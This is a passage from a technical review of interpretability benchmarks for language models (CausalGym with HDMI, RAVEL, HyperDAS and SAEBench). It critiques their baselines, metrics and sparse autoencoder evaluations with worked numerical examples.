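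HDMI is the most consistent method, but on Llama another method beats it on five of the 13 tasks. In the four of these that appear in the table, HDMI has a completeness of 1.00 but loses on selectivity, which falls to 0.47 on the last one. On the reflexive task with a prepositional phrase, FGSM is more selective than HDMI on Llama (0.99 against 0.83), but its completeness is only 0.53, so HDMI is still more reliable. On Pythia-70M the two are practically tied on that task.

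The Wikipedia row deserves the most weight because the concept to preserve there is closely related to the targeted one. HDMI clearly leads on both models.

Much of HDMI's lead on Pythia-70M comes from the weakness of its competitors. For some tasks, the probes that guide the other edits reached only about 70% accuracy, but Khorasani and colleagues say they then gave these probes more training data to stabilize the results. On four tasks, AlterRep's completeness is exactly 0.5000. Every CausalGym pair runs in both directions, so an edit that always makes the probe answer "plural", regardless of the intended value, gets exactly this score.

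Some of the figures also look like copying errors. On Llama, HDMI's three scores are identical to four decimal places on the two subordinate-clause tasks, and so are AlterRep's. For PGD on the Wikipedia sentences with Pythia-70M, the main table gives a reliability of 0.61, but the appendix gives 0.47, and all three scores there are the same as Llama's. The tables have no standard errors, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

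### The order from BERT does not carry over

On the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep scores much higher than the attacks on Llama, as it did in BERT's final layer, but both attacks score higher than AlterRep on Pythia-70M. The CausalGym results don't consistently favor either approach. Across all 13 tasks, FGSM is more reliable than AlterRep on seven with Llama and eight with Pythia-70M, while AlterRep is more reliable on four with each model. FGSM and PGD scored almost the same on BERT, but on these models their scores often differ widely on the same task.

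The Pythia-70M result at least agrees with the later results of Canby and colleagues, who found the attacks ahead of AlterRep in all three larger Pythia models. But FGSM scored 0.92 to 0.95 in those models, compared with 0.61 in Pythia-70M. The choice of settings may account for some of this gap. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three values of ε, and the smallest, 0.5, was more than four times the best value for BERT. Activations differ in scale between models, so 0.5 may not be too large for Pythia, but with only three values they could easily have missed the best one. The experiments also cover only the final layer, so they can't show whether the attacks move ahead in earlier layers, as they do in BERT.

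### Forcing a word is not the same as changing a concept

With HDMI, the researcher supplies the word whose choice the experiment is meant to explain. If the model then outputs "are", we learn only that a large enough intervention can produce "are", which we already knew. Replacing w(are) with w(dog) in the same formula would produce "dog", but this would not show that the model had been choosing between "is" and "dog" on the basis of number. Arora and colleagues built their control task to detect this kind of success in DAS, but Khorasani and colleagues use CausalGym's sentences without its control.

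They do avoid the most direct circularity, because they score HDMI only with validation probes, not with the words the model then produces. High completeness then means that pushing the model towards "are" also makes a separate classifier predict a plural subject. This would be informative in an early layer, but in the final layer the classifier may be detecting the model's choice of verb. Whenever the model gets agreement right, "the subject is plural" and "the next word is a plural verb" are true of the same sentences, so a probe that detects either one fits the labels equally well. A linear probe with weights along d would be right exactly as often as the model, and HDMI moves the activation along d.

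The Wikipedia sentences make this a little harder because the verb varies. One sentence needs "lock" or "locks" and another "open" or "opens", so the probe has to find something these pairs share. HDMI's completeness of 0.94 on Llama suggests that the difference between "lock" and "locks" includes a general component for plural verbs, though this component may still describe the upcoming verb rather than the subject. Sentences on which the model chooses the wrong verb would help distinguish these possibilities, since their subject and predicted verb differ in number, but Khorasani and colleagues don't report them separately.

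The case for using the output head is therefore only half convincing. Using the output head guarantees that the edit acts on something the model uses. But HDMI requires a different word for each value of the concept, so the researcher must assume from the start that the concept determines the next word, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

A second method in the paper, lookahead HDMI, illustrates the problem. It edits running text by also adjusting the activations before the word to be changed. When the user changed "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset", the model wrote "we were". In a less successful example, the user replaced "his" with "her" in a sentence about a boy and his bag. The sentence still referred to a boy, but the next one began with "She". Khorasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the activation now encodes the other gender. A simpler explanation is that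 the model was following the words "her own bag". Later steps receive only the word an earlier step produced, not its final-layer activation, so an unedited model given the same text might also continue with "She".

Even a real change in the output can have several causes. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza edit the final activation of models that process images and text, and note that a change in behavior may reflect better use of the image, general instability or damage. They vary the strength of the edit to separate these cases. HDMI doesn't allow such a comparison because it uses a fixed 30 steps.

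A more informative design uses one word to guide the edit and measures the effect on another. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) does this for questions that need an intermediate answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where someone was born, a model might first work out that the country is France. The paper uses the logit lens, which applies the output head to middle-layer activations, to remove the intermediate answer from those activations, and then measures how far the probability of the final answer falls. The edit still relies on the model's own output head, but lowering the score of "France" in a middle layer doesn't by itself lower the score of "Paris" at the end. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the layers in between must have responded to the edit.

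## RAVEL: changing one fact about an entity and keeping the rest

In *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) edited one fact about an entity, such as the continent of a city, and then tested whether the model still correctly answered questions about the entity's other facts. They used the model's output to measure both the intended effect of the edit and its damage to other concepts, so they needed no validation probes.

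### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers 23 attributes of five types of entity:

| Entity type | Number of entities | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, color, size, texture |
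| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

An attribute prompt is meant to be completed with one attribute of an entity, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts begin with a few solved examples or are formatted like a data file. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions an entity but doesn't call for any of its attributes. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia.

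The RAVEL paper tested Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and kept the entities and prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, on which the model's average accuracy was between 94% and 97%, depending on the entity type.

RAVEL divides its data in two ways: the Entity setting tests new entities in the templates used for training, while the Context setting tests the training entities in new templates. In the Context setting, linear probes at layer 7 identified nearly every attribute with 100% accuracy. In the Entity setting, they reached 96% for a city's continent but only 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year. A probe that has already seen a laureate can memorize the birth year, which is the problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were designed to expose. Results on unseen entities are therefore better evidence that a method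 has found a general encoding.

### Paris and Tokyo

Suppose a researcher believes that a certain part of the activation encodes a city's continent. To test this, the researcher runs Llama2 on "Tokyo is a large city" and copies that part of the activation at "Tokyo" into the run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now complete the sentence with "Asia" instead of "Europe". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If the answer changes to "Japanese", the copied part also encodes the language.

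All the edits are at the last token of the entity's name. Llama2 processes text from left to right, so it computes the activation there before it reaches the question, although earlier examples in the prompt may indicate what the question will be. The activation therefore has to contain the continent, the language and the other attributes at the same time, or at least the information that later layers need to compute them.

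Three scores summarize the results for a target attribute A:

- Cause is the share of runs on prompts about A in which the model gives the source's value ("Asia").
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of runs on prompts about the other attributes in which it gives the base's value ("French"). It is averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Cause corresponds to completeness and Iso to selectivity, both measured on the model's output. Iso covers three to five other concepts, compared with one in the BERT agreement study. Because Iso counts only the final answer, an edit that lowered the probability of "French" from 0.9 to 0.5 would usually lose no points. Iso is also an average, so it can hide serious damage to a single attribute. An edit to a city's continent that always overwrote its language but left the other four attributes alone would still get an Iso of 0.8.

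### How each method chooses what to copy

Each method needs a featurizer, which maps an activation to new coordinates, and a way to choose the coordinates that belong to an attribute. Huang and colleagues call the chosen coordinates a feature. The edit maps the base and source activations to the new coordinates, replaces the base's feature values with the source's, and maps the result back.

For PCA, the new coordinates are the activations' principal components. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from these coordinates, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. They then copy the coordinates whose weights exceed a threshold.

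They choose coordinates in the same way for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network that learns, without concept labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line, the encoder, turns the 4,096 numbers in a Llama2 activation into 16,384 features, and the second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values:

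‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

To see why the penalty makes the features sparse, suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the activation from 1.2 units of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a sum of 2.8, or from 2 units of the third direction alone, for a sum of 2. Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second reconstruction, which has only one active feature. Researchers hope that such features correspond to recognizable concepts.

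Converting an activation to SAE features and back can change the model's answers even if nobody edits a feature, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The other methods avoid this problem because they select or rotate coordinates, which loses no information.

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) finds its directions with RLACE, but Huang and colleagues copy the source's values along those directions instead of deleting the directions.

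Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original coordinates, often called neurons, and learns which of them to copy. Each neuron has a trainable number m, and its value after the edit is

(1 − σ(m/T)) · base + σ(m/T) · source

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature T falls during training, which turns a partial mixture into a yes-or-no choice. With m = 0.02, a neuron takes 88% of its value from the source at T = 0.01, and practically all of it at T = 0.001. Training adjusts m so that the model outputs the source's attribute, with a penalty that encourages a small selection.

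DAS trains on the same desired outputs but learns directions that can combine many neurons. In CausalGym, it learned a single direction. In RAVEL, it learns between 32 and 2,048, up to half the number of dimensions in the activation.

Neither DBM nor DAS has any reason to spare the other attributes, because their training covers only the attribute to be changed. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, which also train on questions about the other attributes. The loss becomes

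L(A) = L_Cause(A) + average of L_Iso(A\*) over all other attributes A\*

L_Cause is low if the model outputs "Asia" when prompted for the continent, and L_Iso is low if it still outputs "French" when prompted for the language.

### Results on Llama2-7B

These are the Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types. Full replacement copies the whole activation, whatever the target attribute:

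| Method | Training signal | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDAS | outputs after the swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | outputs after the swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | outputs after the swap | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DBM | outputs after the swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| RLAP | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Full replacement | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |

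"None" refers to the featurizer. PCA and the SAE still use attribute labels to choose coordinates.

Methods that train on the model's outputs do best, and the multi-task loss improves both DBM and DAS. PCA does no better than full replacement, probably because it does much the same thing. For most attributes, it scores highest when it copies the most components.

Copying more coordinates generally raises Cause and lowers Iso. Huang and colleagues found this trade-off across the methods when they varied the size of each feature from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. MDAS is least affected by it, reaching a high Disentangle score with a feature using only about 4% of the dimensions.

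### What doing nothing would score

The table has no row for an edit that changes nothing, but its score follows from the definitions. On a prompt about the continent of Paris, the model still answers "Europe", so Cause is 0, or slightly more if some pairs of cities share a continent. On all other prompts, the model answers as usual, so Iso equals its ordinary accuracy, about 95% on average. The Disentangle score is then

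½ (0 + 0.95) ≈ 0.48

If the model answered every prompt correctly, it would be 0.50.

The other trivial edit, full replacement, copies everything. It would also score 50% if it worked perfectly, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. It scores only about 40% because copying one token's activation doesn't fully turn Paris into Tokyo. On unseen entities, its average Cause and average Iso must add up to 81%, so the model seems to have given neither city's answer in at least 19% of runs.

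The scale therefore effectively starts near 50, not 0. Compared with doing nothing, full replacement and PCA score worse, and the SAE and RLAP score about the same. Doing nothing also gets about half the pairs right in the test set that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses for RAVEL, because half of the pairs test the intervened attribute and half test another.

An experiment in *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) happens to come close to this baseline. A reduced version of the paper's method changed the target attribute in only 0.8% of runs and left the other attributes correct in 97.4%, for a Disentangle score of 49.1.

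Canby and colleagues avoided this problem by using the harmonic mean, which is close to 0 if either score is. Applying it to RAVEL changes the ranking. The table gives average Cause and Iso scores, calculated from the separate results for the five entity types, and their harmonic mean:

| Method | Unseen entities: Cause / Iso | Harmonic mean | Unseen contexts: Cause / Iso | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
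| No intervention (inferred) | 0 / 95 | 0 | 0 / 95 | 0 |
| PCA | 53 / 26 | 35 | 54 / 24 | 34 |
| SAE | 29 / 68 | 41 | 32 / 62 | 42 |
| RLAP | 38 / 59 | 47 | 46 / 56 | 50 |
| DBM | 43 / 61 | 51 | 42 / 57 | 49 |
| MDBM | 47 / 61 | 53 | 48 / 60 | 53 |
| DAS | 48 / 65 | 55 | 64 / 51 | 57 |
| MDAS | 32 / 88 | 47 | 48 / 83 | 61 |

On unseen entities, MDAS drops from first place to fourth because it changes the target attribute in only about a third of runs. It does worst on verbs, changing the past tense of an unseen verb 1.2% of the time. Its Disentangle score for verbs is 49.5, about what an edit with no effect would get. On unseen contexts, MDAS remains the best method by either average.

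The comparison on unseen entities is a little unfair to MDAS, since Huang and colleagues tuned every method for the highest arithmetic mean of Cause and Iso. This criterion can favor settings that change very little. For the language of unseen cities, for example, the best SAE setting under it had an Iso of 91.8% and a Cause of 5.0%.

### Sparse autoencoders on a simpler version

The SAE in RAVEL may have done poorly because it was small or because the classifier chose the wrong features. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, addressed some of these problems by testing four published SAEs and choosing features with DBM, which bases the choice on the model's output. They kept only two attributes, country and continent, and 40 cities with single-token names, and used the same cities in the training and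 test pairs.

At layer 1, the best SAE, from OpenAI, had a Disentangle score of 73 for both attributes. Copying individual neurons scored 71 and 72, and DAS scored 94 and 96. The other three SAEs scored between 43 and 59. Poor reconstruction explains at least part of their lower scores. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and made no other edit, GPT-2's accuracy on countries was 95% with the OpenAI SAE, but 67%, 56% and 1% with the others.

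The baseline is above 50 here too, which makes a score of about 72 less impressive. The data include all 1,600 ordered pairs of the 40 cities, so many pairs share a continent. An edit that does nothing gets those pairs right even when it is supposed to change the continent. When the neuron method targeted the country, it copied 89% of the neurons, and the continent stayed correct in 46% of runs. When it targeted the continent, it copied 12% of the neurons, and the continent was correct in 48%. If about 47% of the pairs share a continent, copying every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give almost the same results. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE may therefore not separate the two attributes at all. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the score of an "empty intervention" for comparison, but RAVEL's original results don't include one.

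Later papers on SAEs often use the version of RAVEL in SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), its default datasets work only with the model Gemma-2-2b. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that a new SAE design scores 0.6 on Cause, roughly double the score of other SAEs at similar sparsity, and 0.65 on Iso. *C2R* (2026) adds a training constraint against splitting one concept across several features, and the RAVEL score stays roughly unchanged.

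### HyperDAS: learning where to intervene

DAS and MDAS edit the token that the researcher chooses. HyperDAS trains a second network to choose it. To change a city's country, it proceeds as follows:

1. The second network receives the description "the country of a city", together with the model's activations on the base and source prompts.
2. It pairs tokens in the two prompts, for example the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and can leave any token alone.
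3. It computes a vector from the description and uses it to reflect a fixed set of directions, usually 128, into the subspace for "country".
4. It copies the source's values in this subspace into the paired tokens of the base.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B. The test prompts are new, but nearly all the entities also occur in training, so the results compare best with RAVEL's Context setting. The Cause and Iso columns are averages over the five entity types:

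| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDAS | 64 | 87 | 76.0 | 74 |
| HyperDAS | 72 | 97 | 84.7 | 83 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 64 | 90 | 76.9 | 75 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all types | 12 | 98 | 54.8 | 21 |

HyperDAS clearly beats MDAS on both averages. Most of the gain in Cause comes from cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, Cause stays at 50 to 56% and only Iso improves. The arithmetic mean is again misleadingly high for the version in the last row, which rarely changes anything but scores 54.8, almost six points more than the reduced version.

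During development, Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS could learn not to intervene when the prompt asked about a different attribute from the one being edited. For example, if the instruction is to edit the latitude of Vienna and the prompt asks for its country, the right answer is still "Austria". A network with access to the question can get a perfect Iso by leaving the model alone, so it never has to find a subspace that separates latitude from country. The researchers prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute.

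A method that has found where a model stores a fact should read the fact from the source prompt and write it into the base prompt at the same place. Sun and colleagues encouraged this in a symmetric version of HyperDAS by randomly swapping the roles of the two prompts when the network chose tokens, which removed most of HyperDAS's lead over MDAS. Without this constraint, HyperDAS usually read from the last token of a three-token city name but wrote to the second-to-last token. This may change the answer effectively, but it is weaker evidence about where the model normally stores the fact.

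Sun and colleagues also report that HyperDAS can reach about 94% on occupations during training by blending the activations of many tokens. The score collapses when each base token has to match exactly one source token, as the final test requires. They describe the blended version as closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

### Does the method fail, or does the model mix the facts?

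Some attributes are hard to separate with any of these methods. Huang and colleagues warn that a perfect score may be impossible because the model may not store two attributes separately. They consider this a useful finding about the model. But a low score could also mean that the method missed a separation that exists.

Swapping the continent feature that DAS had learned also changed the time zone in 62% of runs. MDAS largely separated the two attributes, so the problem was with DAS rather than with how the model represents them. The labels may also exaggerate the entanglement, because many time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent.

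Country and language remained entangled even with MDAS, and so did latitude and longitude. With DAS, a feature for either attribute in a pair also affected the other. On unseen contexts, DAS changed the language in 54% of runs, with an Iso of 28%. MDAS raised Iso to 90% but changed the language in only 20% of runs, so it preserved the other attributes mainly by failing to make the intended edit.

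All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs of attributes despite their different training objectives, which is the best evidence that the difficulty comes from the model. Correlation alone doesn't explain it, since latitude and longitude are among the least correlated attributes in RAVEL. However, both are numbers in a similar range, and the model may encode them similarly. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS also learned very similar subspaces for them.

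If the model derives one fact from another, even a perfect edit will look unselective. Suppose Llama2 stores only that Paris is in France, and a later layer uses this to produce "French". Changing the country to Japan should then change the language to Japanese. This lowers the Iso score, even though the edit changed only the country and the model derived the language from it as usual. Editing the language after that layer should leave the country unchanged. DAS produced effects in both directions, which fits a shared encoding better, though an imprecise edit could also cause them.

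However, all five methods are limited to copying neurons or linear directions at one token in one layer, and the choice of layer matters. For the country feature in MDAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Editing several layers can also help. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applied MDAS to Qwen3-8B on questions about which class something belongs to. Spreading the edit over four layers gave a Disentangle score of 0.67, 0.07 higher than editing one layer with the same total number of dimensions. Two facts can be separated even when one determines the other, as a country determines its continent. DAS separated these two almost perfectly in GPT-2 on the 40 cities.

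A successful edit can therefore prove that two attributes are separable, but failed edits can't prove that they are inseparable. For country and language, the agreement between methods makes a shared encoding likely in the places Huang and colleagues examined. It is much weaker evidence about nonlinear encodings or edits that cover several tokens.

Even features that seem separate inside an activation can each affect several concepts in the output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most SAE features predicted only one of them. The researchers then raised the best feature for each concept to five times its usual maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects on all four. On average, the combined unintended effects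 were larger than the intended one.

Raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other, but each one affected several concepts on its own. The mixing may therefore happen in the layers after the edit, where a better featurizer could not easily prevent it. But raising a feature to five times its maximum may produce an activation unlike any the model normally has, whereas RAVEL copies values from real runs.

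An average score can also hide that an edit works well on some inputs and not at all on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding these groups and tests it on RAVEL and on simpler tasks. The method is to swap a feature between many pairs of inputs, in both directions, and look for a large group in which nearly every swap gives the expected output.

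In one test, they trained GPT-2 to compute the formula "(A and B) or C". At one position, DAS found a feature that seemed to encode the final answer, and swapping it worked for about 78% of pairs. The swaps worked among inputs where "A and B" was false. The answer then depends only on C, so a feature that encodes C looks the same as one that encodes the answer. A medium Cause score in RAVEL could have a similar explanation. An edit meant to copy a city's language might copy its country instead, and would still give the right answer whenever the city's language is the country's main language.

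## SAEBench: removing concepts through sparse autoencoder features

Huang and colleagues tested only one SAE design in RAVEL, and it did about as well as an edit that changes nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight tests. The SAEs were trained on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which 20 to 1,000 are active on an average token.

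Three of the tests are relevant to completeness and selectivity: spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and a version of RAVEL. In the first two, researchers remove a concept by setting some features to zero. Karvonen and colleagues consider this harder than steering the model by changing feature values. Steering can work by changing a few important features, but removing a concept requires finding all the features that carry it.

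### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced this test. They build a classifier that depends on two concepts and then try to remove one of them. With short biographies of professors and nurses, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations for male professors and female nurses only. Gender and profession always coincide, so the probe can use either.
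2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to its prediction.
3. Set the top N features to zero.
4. Apply the first probe to the edited activations and measure how well it separates professors from nurses in a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

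S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base and A_abl are the first probe's accuracy before and after the edit, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. In Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised the biased probe's accuracy on profession from 72% to 91%. If a directly trained probe reached 95%, the score would be 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. The probe's accuracy on gender fell from 77% to 52%, about what a probe that used only profession would get. So in this case the edit was nearly complete, and selective with respect to profession.

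An edit that changes nothing scores 0, so this test avoids the misleading baseline in RAVEL. But a low score can mean that the edit left information about gender behind or that it damaged information about profession. The score also doesn't measure damage to any third concept.

An advantage of the test is that the researchers know which concepts the probe could have learned to use, whereas with BERT an experimenter is trying to find this out. They still have to check that the probe uses both. The Pythia-70M probe relied mostly on gender, but the Gemma-2-2B probe relied mostly on profession, so for Gemma they had to remove profession and score the probe on gender. They trained the Gemma probe on small batches because with large ones its accuracy on gender stayed below 55%, which meant it relied too little on gender to test.

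### Targeted probe perturbation

The second test doesn't need correlated labels. Karvonen and colleagues used five professions from the biographies and five product categories from Amazon reviews. For each class, they trained a linear probe to separate it from the others, and selected the N features that contribute most to that probe's positive answers. They then set one class's features to zero and measured the accuracy of every probe. The paper defines the score as

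S_TPP = mean over i=j of (A_ij − A_j) − mean over i≠j of (A_ij − A_j)

where A_j is the original accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij is its accuracy after the features for class i have gone. The first term measures the effect on the class's own probe, which corresponds to completeness. The second measures the effect on the other probes, which corresponds to selectivity.

Suppose there are only two classes, with these accuracies:

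| Features set to zero | Accountant probe | Architect probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accountant features | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Architect features | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The probes lose 0.30 and 0.20 when their own features are removed, an average of 0.25. They lose 0.04 and 0.02 when the other class's features are removed, an average of 0.03. With the signs as printed, the formula gives −0.25 − (−0.03) = −0.22. The published scores are positive when an edit works, so they must be the first average drop minus the second, which is 0.22 here.

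Unlike the first test's score, this one is not normalized. If half the test examples belong to the class, a probe that has lost all information about the class will be right about 50% of the time. A probe that starts at 95% accuracy can therefore lose about 0.45 in accuracy, the practical maximum for the score.

Both tests apply probes directly to the edited activations without running the rest of the language model. This makes them fast, but as with validation probes, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the features.

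### A shorter version of RAVEL

The third test does run the model. Karvonen and colleagues kept two of RAVEL's entity types and three attributes for each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. The swap and the scores work as they do in RAVEL.

SAEBench differs from Huang and colleagues' method mainly in how it chooses features. It replaces their linear classifier with a mask trained on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others. The same training applied to directions learned with MDAS gave a Disentangle score of 0.87, which serves as an upper reference point.

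*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a Cause score of 0.68, an Iso score of 0.74 and a Disentangle score of 0.71 for a 65,000-feature SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs. If an edit that changes nothing has a Disentangle score of about 0.5 here too, this SAE's score is a little over halfway from that baseline to the MDAS score.

### The best SAEs are not the best at reconstruction

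Matryoshka SAEs did best on all three tests, at least among the largest SAEs with 40 to 200 active features. This design learns nested groups of features, and the smaller groups have to rebuild the activation on their own. The original ReLU design did worst on all three.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. By this measure, Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of the seven designs with fewer than 100 active features. ReLU SAEs ranked last here too, so the weakest design is the same across the measures, but the best is not.

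One reason may be a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two, without hurting reconstruction, by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". If a researcher then switches off what looks like the mammal feature, the removal is incomplete because the "pig" feature still encodes the information that a pig is a mammal.

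Larger SAEs also tend to split a concept into narrower features. As the SAE grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, the score for spurious correlation removal fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The decline in the non-nested designs persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied N between 5 and 500, which suggests that it didn't happen simply because a fixed N is a smaller share of a larger SAE's features.

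The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappears above 200 active features, and on Pythia-160M they had no lead in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test.

The best level of sparsity also depends on the test. Spurious correlation removal works best with a moderate number of active features, while targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL work best with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into one feature. But their 2024 paper also suggests that having more active features could raise targeted probe perturbation scores by chance. An untrained SAE with random weights did relatively well on that test, with about 9,000 active features in a space of only 2,304 dimensions. With so many random directions, some will happen to line up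 with a given probe, and the selection step will find them.

### Switching off more features

Karvonen and colleagues base their main comparisons on N = 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect. The order of the designs stays much the same for N between 5 and 50 but breaks down at 500. The scores themselves depend heavily on N, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows for two Gemma Scope SAEs (SCR is spurious correlation removal and TPP is targeted probe perturbation):

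| N | SCR, 16,000 features | SCR, 65,000 features | TPP, 16,000 features | TPP, 65,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

With 20 features turned off, the larger SAE reaches only about a tenth of the practical maximum for TPP. If these are the right features, each profession is spread over far more than 20 features. SCR peaks at 50 or 100 features, presumably because removing more damages the concept that the probe should keep.

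### Do the two removal tests measure SAE quality?

David Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench and wrote this audit of it, recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

His strongest evidence comes from artificial activations, which he built by adding up known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them and constructed a perfect one from the true features. On SCR with N = 10, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across the SAEs, the rank correlation between the SCR score and how closely the learned features matched the true ones was 0.65 at N = 10, but −0.15 at N = 100 and −0.64 at N = 500. The fall at large N is understandable, because the concept to remove consisted of only one or two true features, so an accurate SAE also loses many unrelated ones. This explains the perfect SAE's score at N = 10 less convincingly.

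For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 at N = 10 and 0.60 at N = 500. It was higher, at 0.42 and 0.71, for rare features that Chanin assumed the SAEs were too small to learn. A test of SAE quality should show no correlation for those features.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TPP scores at N = 50 or more fell as training went on, for every SAE he tested. SCR scores fell at N = 500, and for two of four SAEs they also fell at N = 10. Taken at face value, these results would mean that training makes SAEs worse.

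In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite: both scores rose during training. One difference is that, for their main results, they used a language model to discard features without a recognizable link to the relevant concepts. SAEBench omits this filter to avoid its cost and possible biases. Scores with and without it had correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. But the random SAE did well on TPP only without the filter, so the filter may have kept poorly trained SAEs from scoring well.

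SAEBench's version of RAVEL gives more consistent scores than TPP. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to show a real difference. The threshold is 0.004 for RAVEL's Disentangle score and 0.083 for TPP with N = 50, which is almost as large as the average TPP score of 0.094. However, he could not check RAVEL against known features because it requires a real language model.

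Another of his experiments supports all three tests by showing that interventions can detect a fault that probes miss. He shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature still responded to the right inputs but added the wrong direction to the activation. Probes that only read the features did as well as before, with 86% accuracy. SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

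### What the reconstruction leaves out

The score of 0.29 is well below the roughly 0.5 we would expect with no edit. An SAE edit can score this low because it replaces the activation x with an imperfect reconstruction x̂, and losing the error e = x − x̂ does damage of its own.

In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues avoid this damage by adding e back after the edit. The result is

x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ

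where the sum runs over the features set to zero, fᵢ is a feature's value and dᵢ its direction in the decoder. Nothing else changes, so a poor reconstruction can't harm other concepts. But any information about the target concept in e survives the edit, whichever features the researcher chooses.

In RAVEL, SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error e, because adding it back lowered Cause and often lowered Disentangle by about 0.02. A plausible reason is that e still contains information about the original city. As a result, every edit also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

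Chaudhary and Geiger measured this price in GPT-2 small. Their results at layer 1, where the best SAE only matched individual neurons at separating a city's country from its continent, are much like those at layer 5:

| Method at layer 5 | Disentangle, country edit | Disentangle, continent edit | Countries correct after reconstruction alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Neurons | 73 | 72 | 100 |
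| OpenAI SAE | 70 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 64 | 62 | 77 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 44 | 39–40 | 83–84 |

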